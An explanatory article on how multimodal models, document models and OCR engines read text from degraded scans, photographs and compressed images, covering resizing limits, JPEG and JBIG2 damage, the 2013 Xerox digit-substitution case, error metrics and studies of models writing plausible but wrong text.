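# Reading text in degraded documents, scans and compressed screenshots with multimodal models

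## How a multimodal model reads text from an image

Optical character recognition (OCR) turns an image of text into characters that a computer can search, copy and calculate with. Attempts to read print by machine go back to the 1910s. By the 1950s, dedicated devices compared the optical pattern of each character with stored templates, according to the survey by Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), *OCR in the Foundation Model Era*. For decades afterwards, people used programs built only for OCR. Now they also use multimodal models to read images such as invoices, identity cards, archive scans, phone photographs of paper and screenshots. These are language models that accept images as well as text, and many papers call them vision-language models.

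Many of these images are degraded, meaning they have lost quality in a way that makes their text harder to read. Blur, low resolution, glare, creases and lossy compression are all forms of degradation. When given a degraded image, a multimodal model often returns fluent but incorrect text with no sign of uncertainty. Following one image from upload to answer helps show how this can happen.

### From photograph to tokens

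A user might upload a phone photograph of a printed invoice to a general model (a multimodal model built for all purposes, such as Gemini, GPT, Claude or Qwen-VL) and ask for the amount due. The photograph is 1,500 pixels wide and 2,000 high, and the total at the bottom of the invoice is €1,480.00.

The provider's software may shrink the photograph before the model receives it. Anthropic's *Vision* guide gives the limits for the Claude models, which take in an image as blocks of 28×28 pixels. Claude 4.7 and later models accept up to 4,784 blocks, so this photograph, at 3,888, passes unchanged. The other Claude models accept up to 1,568, so for them the software reduces the photograph to 952×1,269 pixels, which shrinks a 17-pixel-tall digit to about 11 pixels.

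Other providers set different limits. OpenAI keeps images at their original size by default for GPT-6 Astra, but its "high" setting reduces them to at most 2,500 blocks of 32×32 pixels. Google's *Media resolution* page gives its limits in tokens (the units a language model works in). For Gemini 3 and 4, the limit is about 1,120 tokens per image by default and 2,240 at the setting Google recommends for operating a computer. The same file can therefore reach two models at quite different levels of sharpness, and the person who uploaded it sees only the original.

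The next steps are easier to follow in an open model, because its developers publish the design. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes three parts: a vision encoder, a small connecting network called a merger, and a language model. The software first cuts the image into square patches. In the 2-billion-parameter version, each patch is 16 pixels on a side, according to *ReLoop-UME* (2026), a paper that builds on the model. At this stage a patch consists only of colour values, 768 in total (256 pixels times three colours).

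The vision encoder turns each patch into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents what the patch contains. It also passes information between patches, so the vector for the right half of an "8" can also reflect the left half. The merger then compresses each group of 2×2 patches into one visual token, which covers 32×32 pixels. The invoice becomes roughly 2,900 visual tokens.

The boundary between visual tokens can cut through a character. On this invoice, one token might cover two digits and part of a third. Some models compress images much more. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), Gemma 3, an open Google model, fits every image into 896×896 pixels, encodes it as 4,096 patch vectors, and averages these down to 256 visual tokens. Each token represents a square of 56×56 pixels.

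The visual tokens now go to the language model. In Qwen2.5-VL, these vectors are placed in the model's context beside the vectors for the words of the request (*A failure of Imagination*, 2026). Qwen3-VL, the next generation, also feeds features from three depths of the encoder into the first three layers of the language model to preserve more visual detail. The language model works directly from the vectors, so the system never needs to list the characters on the page.

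It writes the answer one token at a time. A text token may be a word, a piece of a word or a few digits. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the software picks one, usually the likeliest or close to it, and the choice joins the context for the next step. If I is the image, p the request and y₁, y₂, y₃ the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is

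P(y | I, p) = P(y₁ | I, p) × P(y₂ | y₁, I, p) × P(y₃ | y₁, y₂, I, p) × …

*Hawkeye* (2026), a study of illegible text, describes the standard method as searching for the most probable answer, either by choosing the most probable token at each step or by tracking several candidate answers at once.

Suppose the model has written "€1,4" and the next digit on the paper is smudged. The pixels fit an 8 and a 3 about equally well. The choice also depends on the text so far and on the model's language prior, which is its expectation of which text is likely before it looks at the image. The model produces a next token however weak the evidence is, and that token will be a digit unless training has made some mark for "unreadable" a probable continuation. The user receives only the characters, so they can't see that 8 and 3 were nearly tied in the model's probabilities.

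### OCR engines and document models

A conventional OCR engine processes the same invoice differently. In *PP-OCRv6*, a current example built at Baidu by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), one network finds the regions that contain text. The software then cuts out each line and scales it to a height of 48 pixels, and a second network turns the strip into a row of narrow columns, running left to right.

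For each column, the network gives a probability to each character and to a "blank". A rule called connectionist temporal classification (CTC) then merges repeats and drops the blanks, so the column readings 1 1 – 4 – 8 8 – 0, where – marks a blank, become 1480. The engine decodes all columns in parallel, so no character depends on those already written, although neighbouring columns share visual information.

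During training, Zhang and colleagues attach an extra branch that acts as an implicit language model and shapes the features the recogniser learns. The finished engine runs without this branch. The engine's largest version has 34.5 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), compared with 235 billion in the largest Qwen3-VL.

An engine also returns more than text. PyTorch (2024) gives the example of docTR, Mindee's open engine, which locates words and then recognises the characters in each. Given a picture of a single word, docTR returns "MAGAZINE" with a confidence of 0.987. For a whole page, it also returns each word's position, so a clerk can sort the words by confidence and find them on the page. General models can give positions on request, but Li and colleagues point out that the plain Markdown or HTML from a generative reader usually has no link back to regions of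 the image.

Document models are multimodal models trained specifically to transcribe pages, and most are small. *LightOnOCR* (2026) describes one with a billion parameters that transcribes a page without any instruction. *HunyuanOCR-1.5* (2026) describes another that accepts images up to 4K resolution and writes tables and formulas directly as markup.

Some document models read a page in stages. In PaddleOCR-VL, a layout stage divides the page into regions, and a 0.9-billion-parameter model reads them. Reading shorter passages keeps some errors within one region, but if the layout stage misses a region, no later step can restore its text.

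Internally, a document model is far more like a general model than like an OCR engine. LightOnOCR's developers started from the pretrained language model Qwen3, and *PaddleOCR-VL* (2025) describes generating text one token at a time with a small version of Baidu's ERNIE. In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) describe general models as having strong language priors, document models as having weaker ones, and OCR engines as having essentially none.

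### What people ask a reader to do

The simplest task is transcription, or copying out the text on the page. Li and colleagues define OCR this way, and say the output should contain all the text, notation and structure visible in the chosen area, and nothing that the image doesn't support. They treat other uses of document reading as separate tasks that build on OCR.

A model can extract only named fields from a document. From an invoice, for example, a company may want only the supplier, invoice number, date and total for a database. The output then omits the rest of the page, including line items that might have shown the total to be wrong.

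Question answering can require reasoning as well as reading. If a user asks when payment on an invoice is due, the date may be printed on the page, or the model may have to add 30 days to the invoice date. In the second case, a wrong answer can come from a misreading or an arithmetic error, and the user can't tell which from the answer alone.

A computer-use agent is a model that operates software by looking at screenshots and sending clicks and keystrokes, for instance to copy the total into a payment form. It has to get both the text and its position right. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* guide explains that Claude gives positions in the resized image, and uses the example of a 1,075×1,520-pixel page that shrinks to 924×1,307. A point that Claude places at (462, 653.5) is at (537.5, 760) on the original. If the surrounding software doesn't convert the coordinates, the click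 lands in the wrong place even when the model has read the button correctly.

### Silent misreadings

A silent misreading occurs when a model returns wrong text with no sign of uncertainty. For example, it might read an invoice total of €1,480.00 as €1,430.00, or the contact name Petersen as Peterson.

Neither answer looks wrong without the image for comparison. Almost any string of digits could be an amount, and €1,430.00 is correctly formatted. Peterson is a real surname, more familiar to many readers than Petersen, and a spelling checker would not flag it. If the output had been "1,4B0.00" or "Petcrscn", most people would have checked the photograph. A wrong word in ordinary prose often makes its sentence stop making sense, so people notice it, but a wrong amount or name can still fit the surrounding text, and the error then passes unnoticed into the payment or the record.

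An OCR engine can also confuse an 8 with a 3, but garbled characters and confidence scores sometimes warn the reader of its errors, while a fluent sentence from a general model gives no such warning. *Seeing is Believing?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows Qwen2.5-VL-7B returning values that were not in the degraded image.

What counts as a correct reading depends on how much of the text survives. He and colleagues built a test from identity cards, receipts, invoices and similar documents, and sorted characters into three classes, each with its own right answer:

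| State of the character | Correct output |
|---|---|
| Legible | Copy it exactly |
| Partly obscured, but a person can still recognise it | Include it, and identify it as damaged |
| Gone | Leave a space |

In one worked example, the word "Beautiful" has six clear letters, a partly covered "e", and no trace of the "t" and "i". Any English speaker could correctly supply the two missing letters, but the transcription rule still requires a gap because they would come from knowledge of English and not from the image. The reason for the rule is clearer with "€1,4▯0.00", where any of ten digits could fill the gap and the surrounding characters don't help to choose between them. A guess there would look exactly like a reading and would usually be wrong.

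A model can also misread legible text by rewriting it, which means replacing unusual text with a more expected form. Lee and colleagues give the example of the typo "prbolem", which a multimodal model will often return as "problem". Here the letters are visible in the image, whereas a missing digit leaves the model no evidence to use, so the two failures may need different remedies.

"Legible" here means that a careful person could read the text from the image alone. Text that is legible in the original file may not be legible in the reduced copy the model receives. A clerk may open an invoice at full size and read the total easily, while in the model's copy an 8 looks almost the same as a 3. Anyone checking why a reading failed should look at the image at the size the model received.

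### Four common scores

Character error rate (CER) measures how far a transcription is from the true text. Count the fewest single-character edits that turn one into the other, and divide by the length of the true text:

CER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of substituted characters, D the number missing from the transcription, I the number of extra ones, and N the number of characters in the true text. Suppose the true text is "Petersen 1,480.00", which has 17 characters including the space, and the model returns "Peterson 1,430.00". The model substituted two characters and neither dropped nor added any, so CER = 2/17, or about 11.8%. Because extra characters count in the numerator, a model that keeps generating text past the end of the true text can score above 100%.

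Word error rate (WER) uses the same formula with words in place of characters. Both words in the example are wrong, so WER is 2/2, or 100%. Chinese has no spaces between words, and Lee and colleagues count characters on Chinese pages, which makes WER and CER the same. They also strip special characters and collapse white space before counting. These choices change the result, so two published error rates are comparable only if both teams cleaned the text the same way.

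For fields and questions the usual score is exact match, also called accuracy. It gives 1 to an answer identical to one of the accepted answers and 0 to anything else, as in the definition that *DocIntent* (2026), a paper on questions about photographed documents, uses:

exact match = (answers identical to an accepted answer) / (all questions)

Average normalised Levenshtein similarity (ANLS) gives partial credit instead. *Scene Text Visual Question Answering* (2019) introduced it so that a small recognition slip would not cost a model the whole mark. The Levenshtein distance is the same minimum count of edits as in CER. Dividing it by the length of the longer string, as *Focusing by Contrastive Attention* (2025) spells out, gives a normalised distance NL between 0 and 1. For a model's answer o and an accepted answer a,

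s(a, o) = 1 − NL(a, o) if NL(a, o) < 0.5, and 0 otherwise

ANLS = (1/N) × Σᵢ maxⱼ s(aᵢⱼ, oᵢ)

Here N is the number of questions, oᵢ is the model's answer to question i, and aᵢⱼ is the j-th accepted answer. Taking the maximum means only the closest accepted answer counts. If the accepted answer is "Petersen" and the model answers "Peterson", that is one edit in eight characters, so NL is 0.125 and the answer scores 0.875, while "Lund" would score 0.

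The 0.5 cut-off separates misread answers from answers that are wrong for other reasons. According to *InfographicVQA* (2021), a recognition error is very unlikely to be the cause if more than half of the string differs. That benchmark also converts both strings to lower case before scoring, so a model that returns "PETERSEN" for "Petersen" gets full marks under either exact match or ANLS.

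## What scanning, compression and downscaling do to letters

Many characters differ from another by one short stroke or gap. An 8 is roughly a 3 with its left side closed, a 6 becomes an 8 when its upper right closes, an "e" is a "c" with a crossbar, and only a thin white gap separates "rn" from "m". These details are among the smallest on a page, so they disappear early when an image loses quality, and what remains often looks like a valid character.

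Most damage leaves a visible trace, such as a grey smudge where a stroke used to be. However, one form of compression common in office scanners can produce a sharp digit that differs from the one on the paper.

### How many pixels a letter gets

Printers measure type in points, at 72 points to the inch. The height of a letter in pixels is

height = (type size / 72) × dots per inch × (the letter's share of the type size)

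In most fonts a lower-case x takes up about half the type size and a digit about 0.7 of it.

When software reduces an A4 page to 1.15 megapixels, slightly less than the earlier Claude models accept, the resolution is about 109 dots per inch (dpi). The page covers 96.7 square inches (8.27 by 11.69 inches), so each square inch gets about 11,900 pixels, the square root of which is about 109. At that resolution, the lower-case letters in 8-point type, a common size for the small print on an invoice, are about 6 pixels high (8/72 × 109 × 0.5).

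| Feature of 8-point type | Scan at 300 dpi | Page reduced to 109 dpi |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-case x, height | 17 pixels | 6 pixels |
| Digit, height | 24 pixels | 9 pixels |
| Decimal point, width | 3 pixels | 1 pixel |

To downscale a scan from 300 to 109 dpi, the software averages seven or eight old pixels into each new one. A white gap two pixels wide in the scan is narrower than one new pixel, so it mixes with the black on either side and turns grey. A decimal point that straddles two new pixels becomes a pale patch across both.

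An old FAQ for Tesseract, the open-source OCR engine, gives the size of a lower-case x in 10-point type as about 20 pixels at 300 dpi, and warns that an accurate result is very unlikely below 10 pixels. The reduced page is well below that minimum, but the rule is for one older engine, and a multimodal model may do better or worse at the same size. The newer Claude models accept enough pixels for roughly 195 dpi, which makes the same letters about 11 pixels.

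Offices usually specify a resolution for the whole page rather than a letter height. Bundesnotarkammer's *Checkliste_Beratung durch Systembetreuer* (2021), a scanning checklist for German notaries, specifies 300 dpi for ordinary documents and 600 dpi for floor plans and site plans, unless 300 is clearly enough. Resolution sets only an upper limit on detail, because a badly focused scanner can blur one stroke across many pixels. The US rules on digitising permanent federal records, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *§ 1236.40*, therefore forbid agencies to rely on a scanner's resolution setting alone as proof of quality and require them to verify how well the equipment performs.

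### Damage in photographs

A flatbed scanner holds the page flat, at a fixed distance and under even light. A phone camera has none of these advantages.

If the top of a photographed page is one and a half times as far from the lens as the bottom, letters at the top come out two-thirds as wide as those at the bottom. They lose even more height, because the paper also tilts away from the camera. Software can straighten the page afterwards by stretching the existing pixels, but this doesn't restore the lost detail.

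A crease casts a thin shadow that can look like a stroke, and the paper inside the fold faces away from the lens, so characters there become narrow or disappear. Glare does more lasting harm. Light reflecting off glossy paper or a laminated identity card drives the sensor to its maximum, an effect known in the US rules as clipping. Ink and paper both come out white, and no later contrast adjustment can separate them.

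The damage blur does to letters depends on its direction. If the phone moves sideways during the exposure and shifts the image by a few pixels, the vertical strokes smear into pale bands while the horizontal ones stay fairly dark. Poor focus spreads every stroke in all directions and fills the holes in "6", "8" and "e".

Photographing a screen adds moiré, the wavy bands that appear when two fine grids overlap, in this case the pixels of the screen and those of the camera's sensor. If each screen pixel covers 1.1 sensor pixels, the grids line up only once every 11 sensor pixels. The resulting light and dark bands are about as wide as a small digit is tall, so they are hard to filter out without also removing parts of the digits.

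### JPEG

JPEG is the usual format for photographs, and some software also uses it for screenshots. It was designed for scenes with smooth changes of tone, which small text mostly lacks.

The encoder first separates brightness from colour. It computes brightness as 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue, and puts the rest of the colour information in two other channels. At common settings, it then keeps only one colour value for each 2×2 square of pixels.

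Red text on white paper survives chroma subsampling well because its brightness differs from the paper's by 179 of 255 levels, whereas yellow text differs by only 29. Bright red lettering on a mid-green button can have almost the same brightness as its background, so the letters exist only in the colour channels. There, a digit 9 pixels tall gets only four or five rows of values, and the decoded text has soft, bleeding edges even if the original was sharp.

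Next the encoder cuts each channel into blocks of 8×8 pixels. A cosine transform rewrites each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from a flat average to a fine checkerboard. If f(x,y) is the brightness of a pixel, minus 128, the strength of the pattern with u half-waves across and v half-waves down is

F(u,v) = ¼ C(u) C(v) Σₓ Σᵧ f(x,y) cos[(2x+1)uπ/16] cos[(2y+1)vπ/16]

where x and y run from 0 to 7, C(0) is 1/√2 and every other C is 1. Apart from tiny rounding errors, this step loses nothing.

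The main loss comes from quantisation, in which the encoder divides the strength of each pattern by a number from a table and rounds the result to a whole number. The divisors are larger for most of the finer patterns, because people notice errors in those less. The decoder multiplies by the same number, so a strength that was rounded to 0 stays 0.

For example, a faint stroke on a worn till receipt might be a line one pixel wide with brightness 185, crossing a block of paper with brightness 200 from top to bottom. Only the patterns that vary from left to right matter here. The divisors below come from the example table in the JPEG standard, which many programs use at quality 50.

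| Half-waves across the block | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | −4.1 | 19.6 | 11.8 | −15.0 | −17.6 | 8.1 | 20.8 |
| Divisor | 11 | 10 | 16 | 24 | 40 | 51 | 61 |
| Stored number | 0 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Strength after decoding | 0 | 20 | 16 | −24 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The three finest patterns have gone, including the strongest of all. Each row of the block changes as follows:

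- Before: 200, 200, 200, 185, 200, 200, 200, 200
- After: 201, 202, 197, 190, 193, 202, 203, 196

The stroke is now fainter and about two pixels wide, and a slight dark line has appeared at the right edge, where the paper was blank. With a fully black stroke in the same place, all seven patterns survive. Moderate JPEG compression therefore damages crisp black print only a little, but does much more harm to pale receipts, pencil and text that shrinking has already turned grey.

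The block grid is also not aligned with the letters. A digit may sit inside one block or straddle four, and the encoder rounds each block separately, so two copies of the same digit on one page can come out differently. Cropping the picture and saving it again shifts the grid relative to the letters and adds a second round of losses.

### JBIG2

Office scanners often save black-and-white pages in a format called JBIG2, usually inside a PDF. Ye and Cosman (2003) describe its text coding as based on pattern matching. The software compares each separate mark on the page with the symbols it has already stored. If one is similar enough, the software records only a reference to that symbol and a position. Otherwise it stores the mark as a new symbol. A price list with 300 zeros might need one picture of a zero and 300 positions, so the file is very small.

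In the lossless version, the software also saves the difference between each mark and the symbol that replaces it, so the decoder can rebuild the original exactly. The lossy version leaves the difference out, so its accuracy depends on how closely a mark must match a symbol before the symbol replaces it. According to PDF Tools' *Is JBIG2 soon banned?*, most compressors have a setting for this, and a loose one can replace a 6 with a reference to an 8.

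It is hard to choose a safe limit on differing pixels for small print. Suppose a digit fills a box 9 pixels wide and 14 high, or 126 pixels. Two printed sixes might differ in eight of those pixels because of dust and ragged edges. A six and an eight might also differ in eight pixels, all in the stroke that distinguishes the two digits. A simple count treats both pairs alike, so a limit loose enough to merge the two sixes also merges the six with the eight.

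### The Xerox scanners

In July 2013 David Kriesel, a German computer scientist, scanned a construction plan on a Xerox WorkCentre, an office copier and scanner. The plan gave each room's area in a small box. Kriesel reports in *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents* that the scan showed a room labelled as about 22 square metres next to a much larger one labelled as 14. Cluley, in *Amazing Xerox scanner flaw can mangle numbers in your documents*, reports that 21.11 and 17.42 had both become 14.13.

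Kriesel had switched OCR off, so the machine was supposed to save only a picture. A scan of the same plan as a TIFF file, which on these machines doesn't use JBIG2, had the right numbers. A WorkCentre 7535 made the same errors every time, while a 7556 produced different wrong numbers on each of three runs. In an older scan of a cost table, a 65 had turned into an 85, and someone noticed only because the costs were in ascending order. Kriesel then printed and scanned pages of numbers in 7-point Arial. Many sixes came back as eights, with the dent that an 8 has on its left side, while other sixes around them were correct.

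Kriesel told Xerox about the problem on 25 July. The support staff had never heard of it, but they were able to reproduce it. After a week without a solution, he published his findings. Readers around the world reported the same errors, and some suggested JBIG2 as the cause.

Xerox first responded publicly on 6 August. Tse, a principal engineer at the company, blamed a combination of compression level and resolution, and said the fault did not normally appear at the factory settings. He recommended the "higher" quality level. Of the machines' three levels, the one that compressed most was named "normal", and the web interface warned next to it that "character substitution errors may occur with some originals". In *Conference call with Xerox*, Kriesel recalls a call that day in which he said that nobody could prove him wrong if he disputed a JBIG2 document, and Tse agreed.

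The next day, in *Update on Scanning Issue*, Xerox vice president Dastin went further, promising a patch to disable the highest compression mode and telling customers who used the factory settings, "You will not see a character substitution issue". A user soon commented that tests on two Xerox models showed substitutions even at the highest quality, and Xerox replied that it was confident the images showed something else.

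On 9 August Kriesel reproduced the fault on a WorkCentre 7545 at the recommended "higher" level and 300 dpi. Kriesel says in *Xerox investigating latest mangling test findings* that whole groups of digits matched pixel for pixel, although specks on the test sheet should have made each one slightly different. The sixes that the machine replaced were perfectly readable on the paper.

Two days later Dastin corrected the earlier statement. Because of a software bug, the default and highest-quality modes could also substitute characters, though much less often. According to Kriesel, the bug was eight years old and affected hundreds of thousands of machines.

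Xerox said the risk lay in "stress documents", which its Q&A of 13 August (Xerox, 2013) defined as pages with small fonts, stray pixels or several previous scans. It said plain copying and printing were unaffected. Kriesel's test sheet fits that description, since it had already been printed and scanned. But construction plans and cost tables in small type are ordinary office documents, and a wrong digit does the most harm in them.

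The revised patch covered every mode. Kriesel tested it before release and found that it removed pattern matching completely. The first versions came out on 22 August and the last on 10 October, according to Xerox's *Final Scanning Software Patch Released*. Xerox had no central list of its customers, so nobody knew how many machines received the patch. It also could not correct scans already on file.

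A multimodal model that read 14.13 from Kriesel's scanned plan would have transcribed the image correctly. The digits are sharp, so an OCR engine could report high confidence, and a second reader would probably agree with the first. Matching pixels show that the encoder reused a symbol, but it also reuses symbols for correct digits, so a match doesn't identify the wrong ones. People noticed the errors because a large room was listed with a small area and a price was out of sequence. Recovering the true number requires the paper original or another copy made without this compression.

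### What the standards bodies did

The German Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) publishes a guideline for organisations that scan paper and then destroy it. *German TR RESISCAN bans lossy JBIG2 for legally-significant content* (Johnson, 2015) reports that the guideline prohibited both lossy and lossless pattern matching from 16 March 2015. Johnson describes the rule as mandatory for German federal agencies and adds that KOST, a Swiss archives body, had recently passed a similar requirement.

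The 2017 edition (BSI, 2017) still accepts lossy compression in general, which would permit JPEG, but forbids any method that uses "symbol coding". It explains that faulty symbol coding can change what a document says, and argues that even a correct implementation can't give the necessary legal certainty because nobody can reliably establish that the scan matches the original. The guideline also forbids destroying the paper before quality control is complete. But for large volumes of routine documents, it allows visual checks to be limited to samples, and a quick look at a sample page could easily miss a substituted digit.

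Archive formats are less strict. PDF/A is a family of PDF standards for long-term storage, and its first version permits both JBIG2 and JPEG, according to guidance from the German Federal Archives, Bundesarchiv (2026). The Bundesarchiv prefers the second version, partly because it also allows JPEG2000, which gives better quality at the same file size. It treats compression losses as a threat to a file's integrity even where people can hardly see them, and advises agencies that choose the first version to keep important images separately in a suitable format. A PDF/A label on an old scan therefore doesn't rule out substituted digits, and anyone relying on the scan's numbers needs to find out which compression the scanner used.

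## Why models write plausible text in place of what is on the page

A blurred word can usually be read in several ways. A multimodal model chooses among them partly from the pixels and partly from its language prior, so when it chooses wrongly, it tends to produce text that people often write. A calculation shows how much the prior can matter, and several experiments since 2025 have measured how much models rely on it.

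### Weighing the image against the prior

Suppose a slightly blurred delivery note bears the surname Smyth. The blur has softened the "y", and pixels like these would be four times as likely if the paper said "Smyth" as if it said "Smith". Before looking at the image, though, the model gives "Smith" 50 times the probability of "Smyth", because Smith is far more common in the text it learned from. Bayes' rule multiplies the two:

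odds after seeing the image = odds before × strength of the evidence

odds for "Smith" = 50 × 1/4 = 12.5 to 1

The probability of "Smith" is then 12.5/13.5, or about 93%. Software that always picks the most likely token will write "Smith", even though the image matches "Smyth" better.

These figures are invented, but if they were accurate, "Smith" would be right for 93 of every 100 such images. That makes it a sensible guess, but all seven errors would fall on people named Smyth, and nothing in the output would mark them as errors.

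The model writes "Smyth" only if the image favours it by more than 50 to 1. A sharp scan might favour it by 1,000 to 1, which leaves odds of 20 to 1 for the correct name. So blur can cause an error long before the word becomes unreadable, and the model can read a common word correctly through much worse blur than a rare one.

The model's prior also changes as it writes. If it has copied "Smyth" from a clear letterhead, it is more likely to write "Smyth" further down the page. If it misread the name as "Smith" early on, it is more likely to repeat that mistake, so a name spelled the same way throughout a transcript may still be wrong. The prior reflects the training text more than the document being read. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), a study of historical Uruguayan documents, gives examples of the OCR system Surya turning ambiguous Spanish words into English ones.

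### Why digits are different

For most digits the prior is nearly flat, because one amount is about as likely as another. If the image makes an 8 four times as likely as a 3, the model writes 8 and is right 80% of the time. If blur makes the two equally likely, it is right half the time. If a crease has removed the digit completely, it is right about one time in ten, but the result looks as normal as in the other cases.

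When the surrounding numbers determine a digit, a model expects some digits more than others. For *DiploMat*, Kawakatsu and Ishiyama (2026) built false equations such as 37 × 9 = 533 from recorded pen strokes, so they knew which digits were on the page. Models sometimes transcribed the correct product, 333, instead. To separate these "repairs" from ordinary misreadings, they first measured how often each model confused one digit with another, then calculated how many repairs such confusions would produce by accident.

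Ten open models made 431 repairs in the main test, compared with about 42 predicted from their ordinary confusions. Nine of the ten clearly made more than twice the predicted number. Depending on the model, repairs made up 0.9% to 8.0% of the readings of false sums. GPT-6 Luna made 31 repairs, compared with 4 predicted, and Claude Opus 5.5 made 11, compared with 1.6 predicted. GPT-6.1 Sol misread too few digits for the test to show whether it makes more repairs than predicted.

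The main test used clean images of single handwritten sums, but seven of the ten models also made such repairs when the numbers were set out in columns. If a model repaired a wrong total on an invoice, it would hide the supplier's mistake, and a check that the line items add up to the total would pass.

### Fitting the weights

Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, tested whether real models combine evidence in roughly this way. They gave four open models a question, an image that supported one answer and a text passage that supported another. They varied how much they blurred the image and how many words they replaced in the passage, and recorded how strongly the model preferred one answer over the other.

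They worked with the logarithms of the odds, which turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition:

preference for the text's answer = β_T × e_T + β_V × e_V + π₀

e_T is the evidence from the passage and e_V is the evidence from the image, each measured by showing the model only that source. π₀ is the model's preference when it sees neither. The weights β_T and β_V are the only fitted numbers. A perfectly calibrated observer would have both weights equal to 1, and any other values make it "biased". If a model gave the image double weight in the Smyth example, the odds for "Smith" would drop from 12.5 to 1 to about 3 to 1.

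The researchers fitted the weights on cases where at most one source was damaged, then used them to predict the models' preferences when both were. The formula explained 80% to 86% of the variation in three models' preferences and 69% in Gemma 3's. The models seem to blend the two sources, because a rule that they follow whichever source makes them more confident did much worse.

Document images were especially sensitive to blur. Even mild blur made Qwen3.5-4B switch from the answer in the image to the one in the passage, probably because fine print disappears early. If a user pastes in an email quoting one amount and attaches a blurred invoice showing another, the model may well return the amount from the email.

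The result supports the general picture more than the Smyth calculation. Barua and colleagues varied the evidence but did not vary the prior independently of it, and they scored a choice between two given answers instead of free transcription. A looser version of the formula fitted Qwen3.5-4B best when the prior had only 0.53 to 0.66 of the weight Bayes' rule requires.

### Filling a gap and overriding the page

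A model can produce plausible but wrong text in two ways. It may fill a gap where a character is missing, as on the damaged identity cards and receipts that He and colleagues tested, or it may rewrite text that is still legible. Marking gaps would fix only the first failure, because legible text has no gap to mark.

The false sums belong mostly to the second kind. When Kawakatsu and Ishiyama asked only for the digit in question, the models usually read it as written. When they asked for the digit and then the whole sum in one reply, some replies gave the written digit on the first line and, on the second, the digit that would make the sum correct. About half of the 431 repairs changed digits that the same model had read correctly every time when shown the row of digits without the operator and equals sign.

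This is a problem for the simplest version of the evidence-and-prior account, which predicts repairs mainly where the ink is ambiguous. The same ink was enough evidence for one question but not for another, so the balance between evidence and prior seems to depend on what the model is writing at that moment. When the models were given the same false sums as typed text, none corrected more than 0.7% of them, so they don't simply correct sums whenever they copy them.

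### FaithC4

Lee and colleagues built a test called FaithC4 to isolate the second failure. They took web text in English, Chinese and Korean, altered about 5% of the characters, and rendered it as 1,455 clean single pages in 9-point type. The altered text is the correct answer, and all of it is legible.

They altered words in three ways. Scrambling shuffles the inner letters, so "standard" becomes "sdanartd". Lookalike substitution turns it into "stsndord", and random substitution turns it into "xkpmewqi". They used only the two kinds of substitution on the Chinese pages.

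Fifteen systems transcribed the pages. In English, altering the text raised the word error rate (WER) by at most 0.7 percentage points for the two OCR engines, 3.4 for the document models and 6.9 for the general models. The table shows results for eight of the systems on scrambled English pages.

| Reader | Type | Rise in WER, points | Scrambled words misread | Share of those errors that restored the original word | Scrambled words rewritten |
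|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| docTR | OCR engine | 0.12 | 0.80% | 0% | 0% |
| Tesseract | OCR engine | 0.17 | 0.69% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | General | 0.13 | 0.60% | 0% | 0% |
| MinerU2.5-Pro | Document | 0.61 | 1.15% | 16% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | General | 1.94 | 3.37% | 24% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | General | 2.29 | 3.00% | 27% | 0.8% |
| olmOCR-2 | Document | 3.42 | 4.81% | 59% | 2.8% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | General | 6.90 | 10.40% | 46% | 4.8% |

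The last column, the product of the two before it, is the share of scrambled words that each model rewrote. Qwen3.5-4B rewrote about one in 120, and olmOCR-2 about one in 35. Lee and colleagues write that Qwen3.5-4B rewrites 27% of altered words, but that figure must be a share of its errors, because the four error categories behind it add up to 100% and include no category for correct readings, and the model misread only 3% of the scrambled words.

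In a separate experiment with Qwen3-VL-4B, the figures do count all altered words. The researchers highlighted one word on each of 500 English pages and asked the model to read it. The model restored the original word in 4.9% of scrambled cases, 6.0% of lookalike cases and none of the random cases, where the original can no longer be identified from the letters.

The model rewrote 8% to 10% of scrambled words with four to six letters, 3% of those with seven, and none with eight or more. The paper describes a sharp cutoff between seven and eight letters, but the model rewrote only 20 words in total, two of them with seven letters. The data show that short words are more at risk but can't establish exactly where the risk ends.

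### Errors in the untouched words

Altering some words also led to errors in the unaltered words on the page. Qwen3-VL-4B's error rate on these words rose from 0.40% on clean pages to 2.93% on scrambled ones, a factor of 7.3 and the largest increase among the general models. The rate for olmOCR-2 rose even more, about ninefold, from 0.42% to 3.76%. For Gemini-3-Flash and the two OCR engines, the rate on scrambled pages was less than 1.5 times the rate on clean pages.

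A typical English page had about 600 words, 44 of them scrambled. At its measured rates, Qwen3-VL-4B would get about 2 of the scrambled words and 16 of the others wrong. On average, less than one of these errors would be a case where the model wrote the original word in place of the scrambled one, so such rewriting accounts for only a small part of the rise in word error rate (WER).

Lee and colleagues suspect that the rewriting and the errors elsewhere share a cause, since models that do more of one tend to do more of the other. Skipped text may also contribute to this correlation, because the rate counts missing words as well as wrong ones, and a dropped line loses both altered and untouched words. Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues ran a similar test on Ancient Greek and Arabic in *Reading or Guessing?* (2026). Altering characters raised the character error rate (CER) by 11 to 42 points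 for five multimodal models and by 3 to 6 points for two conventional recognisers. They point out that unfamiliar letter sequences may be harder for these models to read, even when the models don't rewrite them.

A test on real product codes gives some support to that interpretation. Lee and colleagues asked models to find ten-character codes such as B0CNSR37BD in 150 compliance documents. General models working directly from the images scored between 35% and 94% on F1, which penalises both missed and invented answers. When docTR transcribed the pages and Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked out the codes, the score was 96%. Part of that advantage may come from Claude, which is much stronger than the small models that read the images directly.

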